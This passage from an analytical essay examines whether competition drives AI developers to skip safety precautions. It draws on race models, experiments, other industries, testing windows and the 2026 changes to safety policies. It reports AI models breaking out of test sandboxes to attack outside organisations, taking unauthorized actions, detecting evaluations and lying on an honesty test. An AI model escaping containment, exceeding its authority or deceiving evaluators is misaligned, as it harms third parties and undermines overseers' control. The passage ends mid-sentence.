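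Damages deter a company only if somebody can trace the harm to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Tracing harm was a problem in 2026, when Hugging Face at first did not know who had attacked it and some other victims did not notice they had been attacked.

Customers can also reward care if they can see it. Suppose skipping the test would cost the lab sales worth 7. Its net gain from skipping falls from 10 to 3, which is less than the expected loss of 4, so it runs the test. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. In the model, competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier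 may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of the safety it provides. Customers have even less influence over the containment of research models, because they never use those models and cannot inspect their sandboxes.

A developer with a large lead gives up less by taking care. If the lab in the example is so far ahead that skipping the test adds only 3 percentage points to its chance of winning, it runs the test. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a case where a leader can keep racing despite its lead. Its technology is already far beyond what is safe, and it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

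Developers should also be more careful when they bear a high risk themselves. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which unsafe developers move faster and save money but are the ones at risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) includes a similar model, in which more successful strategies spread through a population. When the greatest possible risk of a setback is 10 per cent, developers who always act unsafely do best. At 60 per cent the best strategy is to start unsafely and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it is to start safely and then copy. Containment failures do some harm to the developer. OpenAI, for example, had to pause its training after the Hugging Face break-in.

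A lab's incentive to skip a precaution also depends on how slow or expensive it is, and here the racing models fit some of the 2026 cases poorly. Suppose that skipping a quick check of a network connection raises a lab's chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point and its chance of disaster by a tenth of a point. The added risk is ten times the gain, so the lab should make the check even in a fierce race. Yet four companies' AI models attacked real organisations through a connection that nobody had checked. In the racing models, developers skip precautions because the precautions are slow or expensive, not because they forgot or were too busy.

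## What experiments and other industries show

Models of AI races calculate what a rational developer would do, but real managers may behave differently. There are also too few AI companies for a large statistical comparison. Some researchers have therefore put volunteers in a simulated race. Others have studied competition among scientists, garages, hospitals and airlines, which have longer records.

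### Volunteers in a simulated race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment with 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant played a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units.

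A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, so they could not choose their hypotheses after seeing the results. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a separate test of each player's appetite for risk to predict who would choose Unsafe. Neither prediction held, and players chose Unsafe about equally often at 60 and 90 per cent. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.

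The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 1 unit per round and split the prize, for a total of 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, she earns 2.4 units in that round, finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, her chance of a setback is 0.9 × 1/9 = 10 per cent, so she can expect about 99 units, compared with about 103 if the maximum is 60 per cent. The maximum risk therefore makes little difference to what a player who uses Unsafe sparingly can expect to earn, as long as her rival doesn't respond.

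Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. In the clearest one, people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607 in a logistic regression). If half of such players would choose Unsafe after the rival played Safe, about 65 per cent would do so after the rival played Unsafe.

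The effect of being ahead is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice. The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is a stronger claim than these results justify.

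Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so players who expected to lose could collect the higher payments from Unsafe development at no risk. A real AI company lacks this incentive because it can still cause a break-in when it is in second place.

Even the clearest pattern may not be cause and effect. Suppose one player likes to choose Unsafe and the rival copies him. When the first player chooses Unsafe again, he appears to be following the rival, even though he would have chosen it anyway. The analysis adjusts for each player's first and most recent choices, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

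The experiment cannot show what happens without competition, because every participant was in a race under the same rules. People may have copied a rival's Unsafe move because they feared losing, or because they took it as a hint about how to play. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held competition constant, but still suggest that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure.

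*Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game* (Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex, 2019) reports an earlier experiment that did vary competition. Players decided how much evidence to collect before answering a question, and those competing to answer first collected less. This result supports the race explanation more directly, although the experiment was a game with small stakes.

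### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the team that publishes a structure first gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of quality, such as how detailed the experimental data are and how well the proposed structure fits them. Hill and Stein (2025) used these measures in *Race to the Bottom* to check whether scientists did worse work on the proteins that attracted the most competition.

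They analysed 20,434 structures. To estimate how important each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure, they predicted its citations from facts such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Teams were about 60 per cent more likely to race each other on important proteins. Scientists finished these proteins roughly two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The same scientists also did worse work on important proteins than on unimportant ones, so the result does not simply reflect careless people choosing famous problems.

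Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Adjusting for their size and weight reduced the difference in quality by only about 10 per cent, but other kinds of difficulty are harder to measure. Hill and Stein therefore compared ordinary scientists with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission was to solve a wide range of proteins. These teams published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists, and appeared to care less about being first.

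The structural-genomics groups also produced worse structures for important proteins, but the decline was much smaller. The difference between the two declines was 0.4 standard deviations, or roughly 60 per cent of the decline among ordinary scientists. If important proteins are equally difficult for both kinds of team, this difference is the effect of competition. The estimate may be too low, because the structural-genomics groups still raced to some extent, or too high, because they differed from university laboratories in other ways, such as working on simpler proteins and having larger teams.

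They were also over a year faster on average than other scientists at getting from data collection to a deposited structure, largely because they often didn't write a paper. An organisation can therefore work quickly without being careless if it drops a step that does not affect quality.

Structures that actually ended up in a race were about as good as the others once Hill and Stein had adjusted for complexity, which fits the theory less well. They attribute this to their noisy measure of competition, which records only races in which both teams got close to the end. The theory concerns whether scientists feared a rival while they worked, and a scientist can rush because of a rival who doesn't exist. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the main result depends on indirect measures of competition.

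Hill and Stein also ran a randomised survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some of them that a competing team was unlikely (less than a 10 per cent chance) and others that one was very likely (more than 90 per cent). The first group expected to spend 17 months on the project and the second 11. The second group also scored 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six kinds of checking, from repeating key experiments to proofreading.

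Competition cut the planned time by about a third but had only a small effect on the planned checks. The effect was somewhat larger, between 5 and 10 per cent, for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones, which take the most work. This matches the models' prediction that racing makes people more likely to skip slow precautions than quick ones. But the respondents were describing an imaginary project and may not have wanted to admit that they would skip a check. Only about a tenth of the biologists who received the survey completed it.

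The same pattern appeared outside structural biology. In a survey of 8,237 researchers, the quality index was lower under competition in 10 of 11 groups, and nine of the estimates were statistically significant.

Hill and Stein estimate that later, improved structures closed about 75 per cent of the gap in quality, but the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear. They estimate that this extra work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, depending on what counts as a repeat and how much a structure costs.

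### Garages that passed dirty cars

Competition can also reward a firm for ignoring the rules when its customers want it to. In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want their cars to pass, and garages want drivers to come back for repairs. Drivers whose cars fail are 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010, and counted the other facilities within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each one. Each additional neighbour raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or slightly more after adjusting for the cars' age, mileage and model. About 7 per cent of cars failed, so with each additional neighbour, a facility passed about one in every 100 cars that it would otherwise have failed.

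Garages in busy and quiet neighbourhoods might differ for reasons other than competition, so Bennett and colleagues checked facilities that competition should not affect. These test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and cannot lose customers to other garages. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

Competition also had more effect where cheating was easier. Mechanics could help a faulty car pass by clearing its stored fault data, but the rules made this harder for cars from the 2001 model year onwards. An additional rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. New garages, which had yet to build up regular customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

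These comparisons make competition a convincing explanation, although Bennett and colleagues did not observe the cheating. The result for newer cars is encouraging because a stricter test largely removed the effect without removing any competitors. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not attract customers by charging less and had more reason to offer an easy pass.

### Hospitals and airlines

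English hospitals also competed with the price of each treatment fixed, but with a much better result. In 2006 the National Health Service began letting patients choose between hospitals for planned treatment. Zack Cooper and colleagues found in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) that deaths from heart attacks then fell faster in areas where hospitals had more competitors. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper reached a similar conclusion in *Death by Market Power* (2013), and found that competition had not raised costs.

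Researchers use heart attack deaths to measure hospital quality partly because a patient in an ambulance does not shop around. If healthier patients choose better hospitals, the death rate for planned operations will partly reflect who went where. Allyson Pollock and other critics objected that patient choice could hardly have saved people who made no choice. The economists reply that competing for other patients may lead a hospital to improve its management and care in general. That is plausible, but these studies did not observe each step from competition to fewer deaths.

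Earlier evidence from the same health service supports a more careful conclusion. In the 1990s English hospitals competed partly on price, and the public could not see their death rates. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that this competition shortened waiting times but raised deaths from heart attacks. Hospitals seem to have improved what buyers could see while letting less visible parts of care get worse.

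Airline accident rates continued to fall after the United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978, although critics had warned that airlines would save money on maintenance. The rates had already been falling for decades, so this does not show that competition made flying safer, but it does count against the idea that more competition must lead to more accidents.

Airlines had strong reasons to remain careful, because a crash kills their customers, destroys their aircraft and is widely publicized. Deregulation also left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of safety, so airlines that cut fares still legally had to carry out required inspections.

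Some evidence points the other way. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied large US airlines over three decades and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones. Competition could therefore harm safety indirectly by making some airlines less profitable. Airlines with low accident rates may also have had safety lapses that happened not to cause a crash.

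### Deadlines without rivals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no competitor in approving medicines for the American market, but it does face deadlines. Under a law passed in 1992, it promised to decide on most applications within a fixed time in return for fees from drug companies. Researchers can therefore use its decisions to study haste in the absence of competition.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA found errors in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures within months. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected data covered drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 per cent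 later received a "black box" label warning, the most serious kind, or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others.

The percentages behind this threefold difference correspond to only about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others. With so few drugs, a handful of mistakes can change the result considerably. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but replied that the FDA had also missed many.

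Another possible explanation is that reviewers take longer over difficult drugs, so their approvals are more likely to fall just before the deadline. If difficult drugs are also more dangerous, the two groups would differ even if nobody had hurried.

A follow-up paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found that the FDA's decisions piled up just before its deadlines, and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed that link in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the analysis contained clear errors and ignored other obvious differences between drugs. With cleaned data and additional adjustments, they found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and so had an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't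 make the corrections wrong.

Comparisons of drugs approved before and after the 1992 law also conflict. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that new black-box warnings and withdrawals rose from 21.2 to 26.7 per 100 drugs. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, again including Nardinelli, found no significant change in the rate of black-box warnings. Such comparisons are weak because the drugs and the FDA's readiness to issue warnings may also have changed.

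The evidence that decisions bunch around deadlines is therefore stronger than the evidence that this bunching causes harm. If deadlines do make reviewers careless, competition is not the only source of dangerous haste, and removing an organisation's rivals would not help if its deadlines remained.

### The dispute over Challenger

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on the cold morning of 28 January 1986. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

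Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned of this the night before and recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

The most familiar explanation for the Challenger disaster is schedule pressure. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990, and it had already postponed this launch several times. The presidential commission on the disaster found that the drive for more flights had put relentless pressure on the agency, and that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. On this view, people knowingly accepted a serious danger because they were in a hurry.

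The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years of studying NASA's records. Engineers first found damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. They studied it and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, so the shuttle kept flying. Each time a later flight caused more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted and again judged the risk tolerable. Gradually, they came to expect damage they had once treated as a warning sign. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

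In Vaughan's account, the managers followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. They applied the usual standard of evidence, and the engineers' case about the cold did not meet it. The engineers had only a few data points and had approved earlier launches despite damage to the rings.

The two accounts imply different ways to have prevented the disaster. If the managers knew the launch was too dangerous, an easier schedule that week might have been enough to make them wait. But if they sincerely thought the risk was acceptable, they would have seen no reason to use the extra time, so an easier schedule might have changed little. In that case, somebody would have had to question the O-rings years earlier or require less proof from engineers to stop a launch.

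The accounts partly overlap. Vaughan argued that production pressure had shaped NASA's habits for so long that people took it for granted, and it may have been one reason they kept finding the damage acceptable. Schedule pressure could then have contributed to the disaster even if nobody thought about the schedule on the night before the launch. Its effect is hard to measure because there may be no memo in which a manager chooses speed over safety.

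Even clear evidence of schedule pressure would not show that competition caused it. NASA competed with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites, but its schedule also reflected promises to Congress, the armed forces and scientists. To blame competition, an investigator would have to show that the schedule would have been looser without Ariane.

### Which cases resemble AI development

Much of the difference between these industries seems to come from whether customers or regulators could see poor safety. Competition worked less well where carelessness was hidden or customers wanted it.

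| Case | Who could notice a lapse | Who bore most of the harm | Closest match in AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Other scientists, after publication | Researchers who needed a better structure | Developers racing in secret |
| Emissions tests | Few people besides the garage | The public | Testers whom developers choose and pay |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients and managers, in part | Patients | Safety of AI products on sale |
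| US airlines | Regulators and, after a crash, everybody | Passengers and the airline | Failures that hurt a developer's own customers |
| Drug approvals | FDA reviewers | Patients | Tests with a fixed end date |
| Challenger | Engineers and managers | The crew | Warning signs that staff explain away |

Containing research models has little in common with hospital care or air travel, because customers never see the sandboxes and outsiders bear much of the harm. The reassuring results for hospitals and airlines therefore apply better to the products AI companies sell than to the models they test in private. Airlines also have a safety regulator that can ground a company's aircraft even if its rivals keep flying.

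The emissions tests are a better match in that outsiders bore the harm and could not see the lapse. But drivers wanted lenient garages, whereas nobody buys an AI model because the developer left its test environment open to the internet. The garages are more like companies that test models for developers. A tester that insists on long checks or reports embarrassing results may lose business to one that is easier to work with, as a strict garage does. This is a reason to watch for leniency among testers, and New York's experience with newer cars suggests that making tests harder to manipulate would help.

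Among these cases, structural biology is probably the best guide to how rivalry changes research. Teams there worked in secret, feared a competitor they could not observe and gained a great deal from finishing first, much like AI companies developing models internally. The size of the effect may differ, though, because a biologist who rushes puts her name on a poor structure, while a developer who neglects containment may still produce an excellent model and so may have less reason to hold back. A containment failure can also cause permanent harm, such as the theft of private data, whereas another team can later improve a poor protein structure.

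The survey also suggests that faster work does not necessarily lead to more safety lapses. If AI developers respond like the biologists, competition could make them work much faster while keeping most of their checks.

Vaughan's account strongly resembles some of the events of 2026. For example, the UK AI Security Institute was slow to reconsider open internet access, and OpenAI chose to let work continue after the warnings of May and June. Competition may make people more willing to explain away a warning, but people who have seen several warnings pass without harm may do the same at an organisation with no rivals.

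## Release dates, testing time and safety commitments

A developer preparing a new model must decide how long to test it and what to do if the tests go badly. These decisions are more visible to the public than those made inside a research team, because outside testers can complain about short deadlines and anyone can compare the old and new versions of a safety policy. Company insiders have cited rivals as a reason for some of these decisions.

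### Days instead of weeks

Before releasing a model, companies often let outside specialists check it for dangerous skills such as hacking. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model and soon reached its usage limit.

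Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, and a tester is limited to 100 runs a day. Over three days, or 300 runs, the tester has a 26 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Over three weeks, or 2,100 runs, the chance is 88 per cent. The company could allow 2,100 runs in three days by raising the limit to 700 a day, which would take computing power but would not delay the release. A launch date is therefore a better excuse for a short testing period than for a low daily limit.

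Extra runs can't fully replace time, because testers also have to think of new things to try. In April 2025 the Financial Times quoted a tester of OpenAI's GPT-4 who recalled that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper reported that testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with a later model, o3. Its sources linked the change to OpenAI wanting to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. The Decoder also noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, in which case shorter tests aren't necessarily less careful.

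Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety document about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the first release had been experimental. People were using the model before outsiders could read about its risks, though the late publication doesn't prove that Google did the tests late.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, has a different explanation for the short testing windows. He told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". A tester who demands two more weeks may not be invited back. On this view, a company with no rivals could also rush its testers, since nobody could make it wait.

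Chan's explanation accounts better for why testers accept short windows than for why the windows have shrunk. Access was already voluntary when testers had weeks, so something else must have changed. Competition is an obvious candidate, but testing has also become more expensive and difficult. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one hacking test would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

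Fixed schedules can also make tests less thorough. Anthropic used to repeat its full assessment of dangerous abilities every three months. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company extended the interval to six months in 2024 because teams had been prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones. The longer interval may have allowed better work, but it also meant a model could change more between assessments.

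Government testing could make outside testers less dependent on the companies' goodwill. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that a US government testing centre would examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In August 2026 the leading companies agreed to a broader but still voluntary framework for government review. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell how much time the reviewers get.

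The government has also delayed releases. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns. A company waiting for permission loses little by letting testers continue. If testers had only a few days even during these delays, the race to release would be a poor explanation for the short testing time.

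Longer tests before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a capable, misaligned model can cause harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators want to start testing during training. A company could therefore shorten its release tests under pressure from rivals and still run its sandboxes carefully, or do the reverse.

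### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic removed this promise on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

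Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in the post announcing it. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, especially in biology. Politicians had become less interested in regulating AI. No single company could provide some of the protections it expected to need, such as security against the most capable state attackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

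Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead" (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

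Two of the three reasons would still apply to a company with no rivals, because the biology tests would be just as ambiguous and the strongest security just as hard to achieve. But that company could keep its promise by waiting until tests and security improved. A company with rivals risks falling behind if it waits, so competition probably did contribute to the decision. Anthropic was acting on what it expected to happen, since it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

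The old promise may also have had a harmful side effect. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous abilities in question. Otherwise the company might have had to stop work while its competitors continued. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, a strict rule in a close race gives people a reason to interpret worrying results generously, and removing the rule removes both that temptation and the protection the rule provided.

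In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety rules that cut into returns. A company with no competitor might face that pressure too.

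Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. If companies copy each other's promises, they may also drop a promise when a competitor does.

Dropping the promise does not explain Anthropic's containment failures. The first of the four break-ins happened in January, before the change. The policy deals with catastrophic risks, and neither version was designed to catch an open network connection at a contractor.

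### Promises that depend on rivals

Some written commitments still depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's first two commitments in the table apply only to models it calls "highly capable", which roughly means models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or would have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Company | If this happens | The company's commitment |
|---|---|---|
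| Anthropic | It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, while it keeps a significant lead |
| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good overall |
| Anthropic | A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
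| OpenAI | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly relax its own requirements, under four conditions |

Anthropic's commitments do not require a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table does not cover, but does not promise to.

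This is unusually direct evidence for the race explanation, because Anthropic has described how it would behave with less competition. It would wait for a strong safety argument if it had a clear lead, but might not otherwise. The model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the same pattern, with the leader taking more precautions as its lead grows. But the policy concerns future models and catastrophic risks, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would check a sandbox more carefully if it had fewer rivals.

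OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

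These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards still depends on its least careful rival. For example, if safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI was at 8 when a rival released a dangerous model at 3, the last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 4.

The reasoning behind the clause is fairly sound for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second model with the same abilities may add little risk. The reasoning does not apply to containment, because an escape from OpenAI's sandbox is no less harmful when a rival's sandbox is insecure.

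Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contained the clause. The framework dated mostly from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the highest danger levels it defined.

### Releases that stretched the rules

Gallagher describes several releases in which companies appear to have broken or stretched their own rules. The article draws on work by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

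OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model the company classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Under OpenAI's framework, this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, and the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. The dispute is relevant to containment because a sandbox has to be able to hold a misaligned model with strong hacking skills.

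The same month, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later said it had also done further tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety document. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, publishing the document first would have delayed the update by about a week.

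xAI's rules were clearer. They barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week after publishing them, xAI released a coding model that had scored 71.9 per cent, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Gallagher attributes these decisions to competition. That is plausible, but none of the cases includes a record of anyone choosing speed because of a rival. A dominant company would also earn money sooner by releasing a model sooner, and it might interpret an inconvenient rule just as loosely. The cases are better evidence that companies judge their own compliance poorly, which would be a problem even without competition.

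### What employees said about the race

More than a thousand employees described competitive pressure in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the day the letter launched. Of the 1,134 signatories at that point, 267 were anonymous and 70 had left comments. thezvi reproduces a count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, about 10 per cent of the company's staff on LinkedIn, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. The signatories were therefore a small minority of the companies' staff, although they included several of the most senior people.

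Some of the comments went further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described incentives to go as fast as possible even if there are risks. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared that competition between countries would shrink margins for error. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder.

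The signatories had something to gain from blaming competition. Doing so excuses their companies' past decisions and supports the case for a general slowdown, which could protect the leading developers from companies trying to catch up. Among their employers, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Employees are usually more convincing when they criticise their company against its wishes.

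But self-interest probably doesn't explain all the signatures. The anonymous signatories received no public credit, and a slowdown could reduce the value of any shares they held. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the letter played down the danger. Signatories who mainly wanted attention would probably have exaggerated it.

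The letter is good evidence that developers feel competitive pressure, because the signatories were in a position to know what their companies expected from moving faster or slower. It is much weaker evidence that the pressure caused safety lapses, because the comments describe incentives and fears for the future.

### Slowing down anyway

Gao's view that nobody will stop alone describes a complete halt better than it describes the smaller stops of 2026. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which were to use its hacking skills to find and fix weaknesses in their software. The company gave up sales to other customers, although news of the model's abilities also served as advertising. About nine weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards, for general use.

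Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments began that April, before any of the disclosures about break-ins. Anthropic used the time to rebuild its review process, and found problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat in more than 10 per cent of the environments. This was real restraint, but it did not necessarily put the company behind, because the freeze did not apply to all training. Some of the work may also have made up for the delay by improving the models, since a model that practises on broken tasks may turn out worse.

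A precaution can also fail without anyone cancelling it, as happened with the environment checks. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers may have been in a hurry, or they may just have made a mistake.

Anthropic moved 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, less than 3 per cent of its staff on LinkedIn. But some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had returned by early summer. These measures are hard to explain if the company cared only about speed.

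Anthropic would have had one selfish reason to protect Mythos, though. It believed that well-resourced attackers might try to steal the model, and a stolen model could help a competitor. Competition can therefore encourage security as well as haste. Anthropic protected its own systems but overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the victims were other organisations. A hazard externality would produce this pattern, but Anthropic may have overlooked the tests only because they ran elsewhere.

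Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped more work after the summer's incidents. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold and, for two weeks, paused the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that "neither is stopping", and Anthropic had resumed most of its training by the end of August.

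These pauses probably put the two rivals at less of a disadvantage than it appears, because both companies paused at around the same time. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for this kind of restraint, where each company holds back as long as it expects the other to. Google and xAI could still have gained ground. OpenAI and Anthropic also had practical reasons to stop, since running the same tests again before fixing them would have been hard to defend.

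OpenAI showed restraint again on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI also postponed selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Altman seems to have worried that shareholders might make the company less careful, a commercial pressure that would exist even without a rival. On the same day, OpenAI launched products designed to work more persistently and independently.

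All these examples are consistent with the race explanation, which claims only that competition makes lapses more likely. They are evidence against the stronger claim that a company in a race cannot take care without losing too much, since a two-week pause was evidently acceptable.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, asks all of them to take similar precautions. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

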